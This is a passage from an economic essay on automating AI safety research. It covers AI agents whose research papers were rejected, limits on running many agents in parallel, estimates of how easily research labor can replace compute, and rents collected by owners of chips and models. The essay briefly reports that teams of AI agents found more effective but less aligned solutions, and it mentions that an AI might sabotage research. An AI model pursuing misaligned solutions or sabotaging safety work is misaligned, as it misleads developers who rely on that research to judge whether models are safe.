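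The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. But the graders rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable hypotheses, dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets, and presented the failures as findings.

Each agent could ask another AI to review its drafts, and this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human graders, but mixed the serious ones with many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

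Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so cheaper labor would not have fixed the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also doubt that more time or chips would have helped much, because the graders objected to the choice of experiments, not their number. When they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model spent the full $3,000 in just over two days and failed in similar ways.

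The evidence covers only two research questions. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively.

The agents' papers were recognizably bad. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a more dangerous possibility, in which research looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. This could happen even if no AI system tries to sabotage the work, because alignment research includes vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Developers could then wrongly believe that a model is safe. More AI labor would not fix this if the added agents made the same errors.

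Wen and colleagues are less convinced that AI researchers need good taste in ideas, and suggest that trying a diverse set of ideas might be enough. That is plausible when a reliable test can show which ideas work, but otherwise someone still has to judge the results.

### Coordinating many AI researchers

Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, argues that there is a limit to how many researchers can work usefully at once. If a factory doubles all its inputs, it can at least make the same product twice. But a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because one copy of an idea is enough. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell therefore adds an input that he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools for dividing work, carrying it out in parallel and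 combining the results:

Effective research input = the smaller of (raw research inputs, parallelization technology)

For example, if today's tools can keep 1,000 AI researchers usefully busy, another 9,000 add nothing until the tools improve. This limit is stricter than the chip shortage that capped the laboratory's output. Doubling both labor and chips doubled the laboratory's output, but in Trammell's model it adds nothing once the tools have reached their limit.

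He gives two reasons for the limit. First, some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If each of ten experiments takes a day and depends on the one before, they take ten days however many chips are available. Second, AI researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and fit their findings together.

Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their records. This may bring a large one-time gain, but the number of AI researchers could keep growing afterwards. The limit never matters if the tools improve at least as fast as the supply of research labor and other inputs. If they improve more slowly, progress may still accelerate, but less than standard models predict. He writes about technological research in general and notes that hardly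 anyone has measured how fast these tools improve.

The Anthropic studies offer some early evidence. When Wen and colleagues let nine agents choose their own directions, the agents soon converged on a few. Assigning each agent a different direction led to faster progress and a better final score. In the later study, 98 percent of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same published technique.

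But more variety did not always help. Chen and colleagues found no link between the range of ideas agents explored and how well they performed. On jailbreaks, five agents that started from five different human ideas did no better than agents without such ideas, and their early variety disappeared within about 20 attempts.

Communication may matter more. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents shared results, the best method for sycophancy closed 17 percent of the gap instead of 23 percent. But they ran each version only once for this comparison, and repeated runs of the same version differed by more than 6 percentage points. Better teamwork can also create safety problems. In another study, Anthropic reports that teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

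A company can keep a coordination tool private, but others can copy the method once it is public. Chen and colleagues released the code for their tool. Nobody owns the time that a sequence of experiments takes, but the makers of faster chips can charge for shortening it.

### Which scarce inputs have gatekeepers?

Chips, frontier weights and developers' records all have gatekeepers, but some gatekeepers have more control than others. A team that cannot afford one provider's chips can look for another provider, but to examine a particular closed model it has to deal with the company that owns it. That company may also hold the only full records of how it trained the model.

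Judgment and coordination can limit research even if every owner grants free access. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could not have turned a larger budget into better papers without better judgment. By contrast, a team of agents working on a measurable failure in a large model can use more chips almost immediately. Gatekeepers therefore have the most influence over safety research that has a clear test of success but needs large experiments or a closed model, and less where researchers cannot yet tell good results from bad.

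## How easily can research labor replace compute?

A team that runs short of chips may still get its answer from a smaller experiment or from data it already has. The elasticity σ measures how easily a team can make such replacements, and the examples so far use an assumed value, usually 0.5. Economists can also estimate σ from what laboratories buy when prices change.

### Inferring σ from spending

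If a laboratory picks the cheapest mix of labor and compute, the production function introduced earlier implies:

C/L = [(1−a)/a × w/r]^σ

Here C/L is the laboratory's compute per researcher, and w/r is the wage divided by the price of a chip-hour. Taking logarithms turns the equation into a straight line whose slope is σ:

ln(C/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Suppose wages double relative to the price of chip time. If the laboratory responds by giving each researcher twice as much compute, σ is 1. If it gives each researcher four times as much, σ is 2, and if only 41 percent more, σ is 0.5.

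Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this method to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to find out whether AI systems could keep accelerating AI research without additional chips. Their data contain 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one laboratory in one year, with 11 from DeepMind. They compared each laboratory with itself over time so that lasting differences in productivity between laboratories would not distort the result. They assumed that AI systems did no research of their own before 2025, so labor means human staff.

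When they measured compute directly, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means labor and compute are easy to substitute for each other. When they instead counted how many experiments a laboratory could run near the size of its largest models, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labor and compute must be used in fixed proportions. They report two standard errors for each estimate, and the larger is 0.66 for the first estimate and 0.42 for the second, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain why the estimates fall on opposite sides of 1.

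The difference matters greatly when research labor is nearly free. If a laboratory initially splits its budget evenly between labor and compute, making labor a hundred times cheaper raises its output about 65-fold at σ = 2.58, but only doubles it at σ = 0.

### Why the two estimates disagree

Whitfill and Wu's second measure divides a laboratory's research compute by the compute it uses to train its frontier models. A laboratory with 3 million chip-hours for research can run three full-size experiments if a frontier model takes 1 million chip-hours to train, but only one if the next model takes 3 million. Researchers who can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of that size can run a thousand times as many. As long as that fraction stays constant, it does not change the estimate of σ.

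The choice of measure can reverse the answer, as an invented example shows. Over several years, wages stay constant, the price of a chip-hour falls to a tenth, and a laboratory gives each researcher a hundred times as much compute. Meanwhile, the compute needed to train a frontier model grows a thousandfold.

| | Counting chip-hours | Counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one unit | falls to 1/10 | rises 100-fold |
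| Units per researcher | rise 100-fold | fall to 1/10 |
| Implied σ | 2 | 0.5 |

Either way, the laboratory spends ten times as much on compute per researcher. This implies σ is above 1 if chip-hours are the right unit, because they got cheaper, and below 1 if experiments are, because they got more expensive. Whitfill and Wu found the same pattern in real data. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and the share of spending that went to wages fell.

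The disagreement is about whether researchers need larger experiments as frontier models grow, so more data of the same kind would not resolve it. Whitfill and Wu had better data for counting compute directly. But they note that if direct counting were the right measure, adjusting for the size of frontier models should not change the estimate, and the adjustment changes it completely.

### How reliable are the data?

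The figures for research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. If the true ratio was different but constant, σ would come out the same, because the error would only shift the equation's constant term. If the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong.

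The assumption is most damaging to the estimate based on frontier experiments, because it holds the number of such experiments constant across laboratories and years. Experiments per researcher can then change only when the number of staff changes.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different Epoch AI estimate, in which experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10 percent. Experiments would then have used nine times as much compute as final training, not a third as much. Different definitions of training may explain part of the gap, but it still shows how little outsiders know about a basic input.

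The other data have problems too. The headcounts do not separate researchers from operations and product staff. Financial statements supplied wages for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, but Whitfill and Wu filled in the rest from job postings, salary websites and news reports. They also guessed part of the mix of chips each laboratory used. And if researchers learned to use chips better, laboratories might have both raised their pay and bought them more compute, so the extra compute would look like a response to higher wages.

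Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with several changes:

| Change to the analysis | σ, counting compute | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| None (main estimates) | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 and later | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse influence | 2.77 | 0.13 |

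They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but 0.89 is below 1, which implies a ceiling on output. In practice this is still close to having no ceiling, since an evenly split laboratory could raise its output several hundredfold before reaching it. The estimates based on frontier experiments stay near or below zero throughout, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because they all rely on the same assumed ratio.

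### What would settle the question?

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They see the same unresolved question of whether experiments need more compute as training runs grow. They say the ideal test would randomly assign different amounts of labor and experimental compute to research teams inside AI companies and compare the teams' progress. This would be expensive, so they suggest using AI labor instead of human labor.

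Their cheapest suggestion is to survey managers on how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. But the answers would have to be very precise. With equal weights on the two inputs, doubling only the researchers yields 33 percent more research at σ = 0.5 and 46 percent more at σ = 2, and few managers could judge that difference. Asking about ten times as many researchers would separate the two cases better, since output would rise by a factor of 1.8 in the first case and 4.3 in the second, but managers would have to imagine a situation they have never seen.

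Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, data, experimental compute and inference compute. They found no data on how much inference compute companies use for research. This gap is becoming more important. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

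Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If most do, researchers can replace large experiments with small ones. Ho and Whitfill admit that only organizations with enough compute for a frontier training run could carry out the second test in full. Outsiders would therefore depend on the owners of compute to find out how much its scarcity limits research.

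### Other values of σ

Most other work on AI research assumes a value of σ or borrows one from another field. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) gives output elasticities for capital and labor that add up to 1, as is usual in a model where σ is 1. Ho and Whitfill also use σ = 1 as a baseline. They guess that compute accounts for 59 to 75 percent of research spending. At the midpoint of 67 percent, doubling the researchers while leaving compute unchanged raises output by only about 26 percent, even though the model sets no ceiling on how far adding researchers can raise output.

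*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a substitution value of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The value comes from an Epoch AI model of automation in the whole economy. It describes how easily research tasks can replace one another, so it isn't evidence of how easily research labor can replace experimental compute.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the most detailed case for a high σ. Its best guess converts to a σ between 0.83 and 1, compared with about 0.45 to 0.87 in estimates from the wider economy. One of those estimates, for American manufacturing, is 0.7.

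Forethought's main argument is that low values of σ imply implausibly low limits on how much additional researchers could speed up AI progress. If the supply of chips is fixed and both inputs have equal weight, unlimited researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold with a σ of about 0.7, and 32-fold with a σ of 0.83. Forethought finds any limit below tenfold implausible, and doubts even a limit of thirtyfold, given what superintelligent researchers could do with today's chips.

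This is a judgment informed by conversations with AI researchers, and it is sensitive to the assumed weights. If compute has a weight of two thirds, close to Ho and Whitfill's midpoint, the limit at σ = 0.83 drops from 32 to less than 8. A thirtyfold limit would then require a σ of about 0.89.

Within Forethought's range, the exact value of σ matters little for the first increases in labor but much more for very large ones. With equal weights and fixed compute, a hundred times as much labor raises output sixfold at σ = 0.83 and tenfold at σ = 1. With 100,000 times as much labor, output rises 20-fold and 316-fold, respectively. No laboratory's mix of inputs has ever changed that much, and Forethought warns that economists usually estimate σ where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold.

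### Can better planning replace larger experiments?

Forethought argues that abundant researchers could generate better ideas, design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop unpromising ones early. They could also improve all the software the experiments use. A washing machine factory has much less room for such improvements, which is one reason to doubt that the estimate from manufacturing applies to AI research. Extra researchers can also analyze each run more thoroughly, for example by saving a model's intermediate results and testing many hypotheses on them.

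Skeptics reply that these savings run out. Once a laboratory has made its experiments as efficient as possible, it needs more compute to go faster. It may need more compute even to keep its pace, because later ideas take more experiments to find.

Forethought answers that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper, so a fixed number of chips can run more of them at a given level of capability. Over the past ten years, according to Forethought, frontier training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. Skeptics can object that only experiments near the frontier count, but this record is good evidence that those experiments were not the main limit during that decade. It does not show that researchers could have made the same progress if the largest training runs had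 stopped growing.

Some findings suggest that research labor cannot easily replace compute. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes University of Chicago research that found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress in 2025 at about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models. If the most valuable improvements show their full effect only in large models, researchers who run only small tests may overlook them.

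In an extreme version of this idea, the available training compute limits how much algorithms can help, so progress would stall if laboratories stopped adding compute, however good their algorithms became. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more optimistic explanation of the same data. Developers may have found methods that favor large models because they were building ever larger models. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for other methods.

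Forethought's remaining arguments concern how flexible research is. Organizations struggle to use a sudden influx of workers, but over time they find ways of working that suit their new mix of inputs. AIs doing research might make this adjustment in days or weeks. AI research also has several possible routes to progress, such as better training data or better tools around a model, and only one of them has to avoid the compute bottleneck for progress to continue.

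Forethought says that unlimited AI researchers could in principle replace an experiment by doing all of its arithmetic in their heads, though it concedes that this would never be practical. The AI researchers would also need chips to do that arithmetic, probably far more than the experiment would need, so the shortage would move from experimental compute to inference compute.

Another objection is that σ doesn't account for the value of better researchers. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much AI progress would speed up if every colleague were as good as the company's best employee instead of its median one. The median estimate was a factor of six. Better researchers could get more from each chip-hour, which would raise overall productivity, A, in the production function, so they could help even at σ = 0. Eight guesses are weak evidence for the size of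 the effect, but AI labor is likely to change in quality as well as price.

### Do these figures apply to safety research?

All of this evidence concerns work that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to train. Safety research uses many of the same methods, but its need for compute may grow at a different rate.

One reason is that a safety researcher can study a frontier model that its developer has already trained. If a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much data, training takes about a hundred times the compute, but running the model on a given text takes only about ten times as much. Whitfill and Wu count experiments by the compute needed for a frontier training run. If researchers have access to the model, this method would exaggerate how fast the compute needed for safety tests grows.

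Labor is also harder to substitute for compute when a safety failure appears only in frontier models, because small models show no trend from which to extrapolate. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI capabilities have risen fairly steadily with training compute over many orders of magnitude, which helps capability researchers extrapolate from small models.

The comparison below is an inference from how each kind of work proceeds, not a measurement of σ.

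| Kind of safety research | What uses experimental compute | How labor could replace it | Likely need for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Occasional tests of a proof's assumptions | Working out more on paper | Very low |
| Interpretability | Running a model and recording its internal values, and sometimes training tools to analyze them | Analyzing the same recordings more thoroughly | Low for small models, high for frontier models |
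| Evaluations | Running a model many times, sometimes on long tasks | Designing situations that reveal a failure sooner | Moderate, but high for rare failures or long tasks |
| Training interventions | Training models and testing the results | Testing ideas on small models first | Low for small models, very high for frontier models |

The value of σ hardly matters for theory. If compute makes up 1 percent of a project's cost, even σ = 0.5 allows a 10,000-fold increase in output, and the team would run out of people who can check the proofs long before reaching that limit.

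Extra labor can replace some, but not all, of the compute used in evaluations. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000, researchers need about 30,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once. More staff cannot change that number, but they may find a situation in which the model misbehaves once in 100 conversations, so that about 300 are enough. To measure how often the failure happens in ordinary use, however, the team still needs the large sample or the developer's deployment records.

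Labor can probably replace more compute in interpretability than in research on training interventions, because researchers can use the same recordings to study new questions, while each new training method needs a new training run. For training interventions, the answer depends heavily on scale, since chips make up most of the cost of large experiments like Chen and colleagues' but not of small ones. A laboratory can use cheap labor to test hundreds of methods on small models and save its chips for the most promising few. How much compute this saves depends on how well the small tests predict the results of large ones.

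A safety laboratory may be more flexible than any of its projects, since it can shift toward theory and small-model work when labor gets cheap. This shift raises the laboratory's σ only if the added work serves the same purpose as the work it replaces. For instance, a proof about a simplified model cannot replace a test of the model a developer is about to release.

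## Who keeps the money saved on labor?

When σ is below 1, a laboratory whose labor gets cheaper spends a growing share of its budget on chips. If suppliers can provide more chips at the same price, the laboratory can spend its savings on more research. If they can't, laboratories bid against each other for the existing chips, and some of the savings go to the chips' owners.

### Ricardo's theory of rent

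In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), the economist David Ricardo explained who gains when people compete for an input that nobody can make more of. He used the example of farmland. Suppose three grades of land yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn (a quarter is eight bushels) for the same labor and capital. While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays for it. Once the population grows and some farmers have to use the second grade, a farmer who pays 10 quarters for the best land does as well as one who farms second-grade land for free. Competition among farmers therefore pushes the rent of the best land up to 10 quarters. When farmers start using the third grade, the rent rises to 20 quarters for the best land and 10 for the second grade.

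These landlords would collect rent without market power, even if there were thousands of them, because farmers outbid each other. Ricardo concluded that high corn prices cause rent, not the other way around. If the landlords gave up their rents, corn would cost the same, because growing it on the worst land would take as much labor as before. Similarly, competition among cloud providers cannot eliminate the rent on chips as long as chips are scarce.

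Ricardo also showed that better technology can lower rent. In one of his examples, an improvement lets farmers grow the same amount of corn with three portions of capital instead of four, and rent falls from 60 quarters to 30. Rent recovers only after the population grows and people want more corn.

Cheap labor may therefore raise or lower the rent on chips, depending on how much research people want. At σ = 0.5 and with equal weights on the two inputs, a laboratory with free labor can produce its original output with half as many chip-hours. If laboratories wanted no more output than before, chips would get cheaper. The examples below assume that laboratories keep spending their whole budgets on research.

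### When the number of chips is fixed

The laboratory from the earlier examples spends $10 million a year, half of it on compute, and σ is 0.5. Suppose this budget is split among many small laboratories, nobody else wants chips, and the number of chips is fixed. If labor becomes free, the laboratories have $10 million to spend on chips instead of $5 million. Since there are no more chips to buy, they bid the price up until it doubles.

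The owners' revenue doubles too, from $5 million to $10 million, so they receive all the money saved on labor. The laboratories' output still doubles, because unlimited labor makes each chip-hour twice as productive, but it would have quadrupled at the old chip price.

The owners' gain depends on σ. The table shows the effect of making labor a hundred times cheaper under the same assumptions. Prices and outputs are multiples of their original levels.

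| σ | Price of a chip-hour | Chip owners' yearly revenue | Research output | Output if the chip price had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.99 | $9.95 million | 1 | 1.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.86 | $9.3 million | 1.86 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 | $5 million | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.14 | $0.7 million | 54 | 50.5 |

Chip owners gain only if σ is below 1. At σ = 1, laboratories spend as much on labor as before, so they have no savings to pass on. At σ = 2, they replace chips with labor and the chip price falls by 86 percent. Under Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58, cheap labor therefore makes chips less valuable, but under their other estimate, which is close to zero, chip owners receive nearly all the savings.

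Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, finds a similar condition for a whole economy. In this model, automation raises the rent on a scarce good only if people spend less in total on the goods that automation makes cheap. Even with a fixed number of chips, the rent disappears if demand for the final product is fixed and each chip becomes more productive, much as in Ricardo's example. In Song's simulation of this case, rent falls from 64 to almost zero. If chips put a hard limit on output and buyers still want more, the rent persists, and in the simulation it rises from 446 to 607. Song used AI tools extensively for the mathematics and says that the proofs still need a final manual check.

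### When commercial customers set the price

Safety laboratories compete for chips with companies that train and run commercial models, and these companies buy far more. Suppose safety laboratories account for 1 percent of all spending on chips. If they double their spending while everyone else's stays the same, the price of a fixed supply of chips rises by only 1 percent. Laboratories that spend their labor savings on chips therefore hardly affect the price, but commercial demand can change it a great deal.

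If the chip price rises by a factor of *m*, the laboratory with free labor can afford 2/*m* times as many chip-hours as before, and each is twice as productive. Its output is therefore 4/*m* times the original level:

| Chip price | Chip-hours the laboratory can buy | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 times the original | 4 times the original |
| Doubles | Same as the original | 2 times the original |
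| Rises fourfold | Half the original | Same as the original |
| Rises eightfold | A quarter of the original | Half the original |

A fourfold increase in the chip price cancels the benefit of free labor. If the price rises further, the laboratory does less safety research than it did when it paid its researchers.

Cheap AI labor could cause such an increase. If a chip-hour can replace programming work worth $50, businesses may bid its price up toward $50 while chips are scarce, and a safety laboratory that needs the chip for an experiment has to match them. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages then approach the cost of the compute needed to do the same work, and labor's share of total income falls to zero. But how much of the remaining income is rent depends on how easily producers can add compute.

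Workers with scarce skills, as well as chip owners, could keep some of the savings. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy that produces AI with labor alone. In the model, as AI becomes more productive, the wages of machine-learning engineers and others needed to build it grow faster than total output, because other industries also compete for them. If people like them are the scarce input to safety research, part of the savings will go to them as higher pay.

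### A single seller's markup

A seller without competitors can raise its price by selling less, even if it could easily supply more. If *p* is the price, *c* the cost of supplying one more unit, and ε the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent, the most profitable price satisfies:

(p − c)/p = 1/ε

If ε is 5, the seller charges 25 percent more than its cost. If ε is 2, it charges twice its cost.

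A laboratory with a fixed budget is in a weak position against such a seller. Once labor is free, the laboratory spends $10 million on chips whatever their price. A seller that doubles the price therefore sells half as many chip-hours for the same revenue and saves the cost of supplying the rest. Before labor gets cheaper, with an even split and σ = 0.5, a 1 percent price increase reduces the laboratory's chip purchases by only about 0.75 percent. The formula has no solution when ε stays below 1, because the seller would always gain by charging more. In practice, as the price rises, funders eventually give up, or researchers switch to another supplier or to work that needs fewer chips.

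The developer of a frontier model is closer to being a single seller than a cloud provider is, and access to the model is scarce only because the developer restricts it. In the nineteenth century, Mill's *On Rent* described a landowner's rent as the price of consent to production. A safety researcher paying for model access would similarly be paying for the developer's consent.

When Jackson and Kanik's model has a single AI producer, that producer charges more than competing producers would, so other businesses adopt AI more slowly and total output is lower. The producer's profit is small at first and grows more slowly than the losses of displaced workers, overtaking them only later. This suggests that small early profits would not rule out large rents later.

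*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) examines a fall in the cost of compute for companies that adapt another company's AI model. In the paper's economic model, cheaper compute always raises the profits of the company that supplies the AI model, but it also always makes consumers better off. The owner of one input can therefore benefit from savings on another without capturing all of them.

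### Several owners of complementary inputs

A project may need inputs from several owners, such as one company's model and another company's chips. *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization* (Linnemer, 2022) traces the theory of such cases to Antoine Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 analyzed two monopolists, one selling the copper and the other the zinc needed to make brass. Each one's markup reduces sales of both metals, but neither takes the other's lost sales into account, so together they charge more than a single owner of both would.

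Suppose, for example, that proposed safety projects differ in how much access is worth to them, with values spread evenly between zero and $1 million. If *p* is the total price of access in millions of dollars, the share of projects that go ahead is:

Q = 1 − p

Assume providing access costs nothing. A single owner of both inputs earns the most by charging $500,000 for the pair, so half the projects go ahead. If two owners set prices independently, each earns the most by charging half the difference between $1 million and the other's price. Each therefore charges about $333,000, and only a third of the projects go ahead.

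| Who sets the price | Total price of access | Projects that go ahead | Owners' combined revenue per proposed project |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | $500,000 | 1/2 | $250,000 |
| Two owners at the same time | $667,000 | 1/3 | $222,000 |
| Two owners, one after the other | $750,000 | 1/4 | $188,000 |

The second owner therefore leaves both the researchers and the owners as a group worse off. The engineer Charles Ellet found the same pattern in 1839, when he calculated that dividing a transport route between two companies would raise the total toll by a third. If one owner sets its price first, as the economist Francis Edgeworth later proposed, the result is even worse, because that owner can count on the other to lower its price in response. When *n* owners set prices at the same time, Linnemer shows that the right side of the markup formula becomes n/ε instead of 1/ε.

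David Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, doubts that this matters much in practice, because markets rarely settle for long enough. He points out that Microsoft and Intel both dominated inputs to personal computers, yet competition among computer makers kept prices down for consumers. The European Commission takes the theory more seriously, and recognizes in its 2007 merger guidelines that a merged firm may lower its margins for this reason (quoted in Salinger, *Introduction to Chapters VII and IX of Augustin Cournot*).

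Whether safety researchers face separate markups depends on the kind of access they use. A researcher who sends prompts to a closed model usually pays one company for both the model and the chips it runs on. Separate markups are more likely when a project combines a developer's weights or records with chips from a different owner.

### Hold-up after a researcher has committed

An owner can also gain power over a researcher after the two have made a deal. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printing press that its owner has installed for a publisher. The publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's costs. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500, so the publisher can push the price down by up to $2,000 a day by threatening to leave. The owner can use the same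 tactic, which economists call hold-up, to raise the price if the publisher cannot quickly find another press.

Suppose a funder will pay a safety team $1 million for a study of one closed model. The developer promises access for $200,000, and the team then spends $600,000 on tools that work only with this model. Before building the tools, the team would have paid at most $400,000 for access. Afterwards, it would pay almost $1 million rather than abandon the study. If it could adapt the tools to an open-weight model and sell that study for $300,000, it would still pay up to $700,000. The developer could also demand non-monetary terms, such as the right to approve the results before publication.

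Hold-up can happen even if the team started with several developers to choose from and became dependent on one only by building tools for its model. Klein and colleagues also explain that hold-up does more damage than the transfer of money, because people who expect it invest less in specialized equipment or pay for backups they would not otherwise need. A safety team might therefore study a less relevant model because no one can take it away.

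Shapiro (2000), in *Navigating the Patent Thicket*, describes how hold-up can combine with the problem of several owners. A company may need licenses from many patent holders, and some of the patents may appear only after it has designed its product. A safety project that depends on several companies' models or data could similarly face new demands from those companies partway through.

Klein and colleagues predict that the same party will tend to own two assets that depend heavily on each other. Newspapers usually own their presses because they need to print immediately, while book publishers can plan ahead and choose among printers. By this reasoning, safety research that depends on one particular model would tend to move inside the company that owns it. This fits Bucknall and Trager's finding that company researchers mostly used their own organizations' models, but secrecy and security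 could also explain this pattern.

### Teece on complementary assets

Inventors often lose the profits from their inventions to other companies. Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his 1986 article, uses the CAT scanner as an example. The British company EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973, lost its lead within six years, and left the business two years later. Hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI could not provide. General Electric and Technicare could provide both, and they were able to copy the scanner's essential features.

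Teece explains such outcomes by how easily others can copy an invention and who owns the complementary assets, the other things needed to profit from it. If copying is easy and an asset is a bottleneck, its owner can extract much of the profit, and an owner with a complete monopoly on the asset might get all of the profit. Generic assets, such as the machines that make running shoes, give their owners little power because customers can choose among suppliers. Specialized assets give their owners more power because customers cannot easily replace them.

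Safety research largely fits the unfavorable case. Its results are easy to copy because researchers publish them, and AI labor gives a laboratory no advantage if every other laboratory can rent the same labor. Chips are fairly generic, so their owners' power depends mostly on overall scarcity, but the internals and training records of a particular model are specialized. However, Teece studied companies that sell products, and a safety laboratory may have no profit to lose. In that case, the owners of these inputs would take part of its funding.

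Teece (2018) adds that the bottleneck can change over time. If chips became plentiful but developers restricted access to their models, the rents would move from chip owners to developers.

### What limits the owners' share

New supply limits rents most directly. In the example with a fixed number of chips, free labor doubled the chip price. Suppose instead that suppliers provide 1 percent more chip-hours for each 1 percent increase in price. The laboratories' $10 million then raises both the price and the number of chip-hours by about 41 percent, and research output rises 2.8-fold instead of doubling.

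Competition lowers the price of renting chips more when a single seller is charging a markup than when chips are in short supply. Rival sellers can undercut a markup, but they do not lower the price much if they have all already rented out their chips.

Substitutes limit the price even when there is only one seller. If a project produces results worth $100,000 with a frontier model and $90,000 with a free open-weight model, the frontier developer can charge at most the difference, $10,000, for access. Ricardo's farmers compared two grades of land in the same way. As open-weight models improve, the difference shrinks. But if the project studies a failure that only the frontier model shows, the open-weight model may be worth nothing, and then the developer can charge up to the full $100,000.

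Long-term contracts protect a laboratory against both rising prices and hold-up. If it secures all the chip-hours it will need at today's price, free labor raises its output fourfold even if the market price quadruples. But if the price falls, the laboratory is stuck with an expensive contract. Contracts also cannot cover every eventuality, and enforcing them in court is costly. Klein and colleagues therefore expect firms to rely partly on the threat of taking their future business elsewhere. This threat is weak coming from a small safety team that brings a large developer little revenue.

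A funder could also buy the scarce input in advance. Teece cites Jack Hirshleifer's observation that Eli Whitney, who died poor after long legal battles over his cotton gin, could have profited from it by buying land before its price rose. Similarly, a safety funder who expects cheap labor to make chips more valuable could buy chips now and keep the gain. This works only if the current price does not already reflect that expectation.

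### Lasting rent and temporary returns

Some payments that look like rent are just returns on past investment. Ricardo compared two equally fertile farms, one of which had buildings, drainage and fences. A tenant would pay more for the improved farm, but the extra payment was a return on the money spent improving it. Ricardo used the word "rent" only for what a tenant pays to use the land itself, which nobody had to produce.

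Chips are more like the drainage than the land. In the earlier example of rent, a chip-hour cost its owner $2 and users paid $5. Suppose 50 cents of the $2 pays for electricity and staff, and the rest pays for the chip. Once the owner has bought the chip, renting it out is worthwhile at any price above 50 cents. Economists call the payment above that level a quasi-rent. At $1, the owner keeps renting out old chips but does not replace them when they wear out. At $5, the extra $3 attracts new supply, which may take years to arrive but eventually pushes the price back toward $2. The $3 becomes a lasting rent only if something prevents new supply, such as a shortage of factories that only a few companies know how to build.

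For frontier models, the temporary return can be very large compared with running costs. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training a model that earns $700 million a year, costs $200 million a year to run, and becomes obsolete after two years. The developer charges three and a half times its running costs but, ignoring interest, only breaks even. If some of its other models fail, the successful ones have to earn more to cover the losses.

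A safety laboratory pays the same price in either case, but the difference matters if someone forces the price down. Land is still there when its rent falls, but if developers could charge only their running costs, they would have less reason to train the next model, and chip owners would have less reason to buy the next generation of chips.

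## Do owners of chips and frontier models collect such rents today?

When a safety laboratory rents chips for experiments, its money goes to several companies. Memory makers supply part of the chip, a designer such as Nvidia sells it, and a cloud provider buys it and rents it out by the hour. If the laboratory studies a closed model, the model's developer charges as well. Any of these companies could be collecting economic rent. Their accounts show how much they keep after costs, but a high margin may only repay past investment, as it did for the billion-dollar model that broke even.

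### Chip designers

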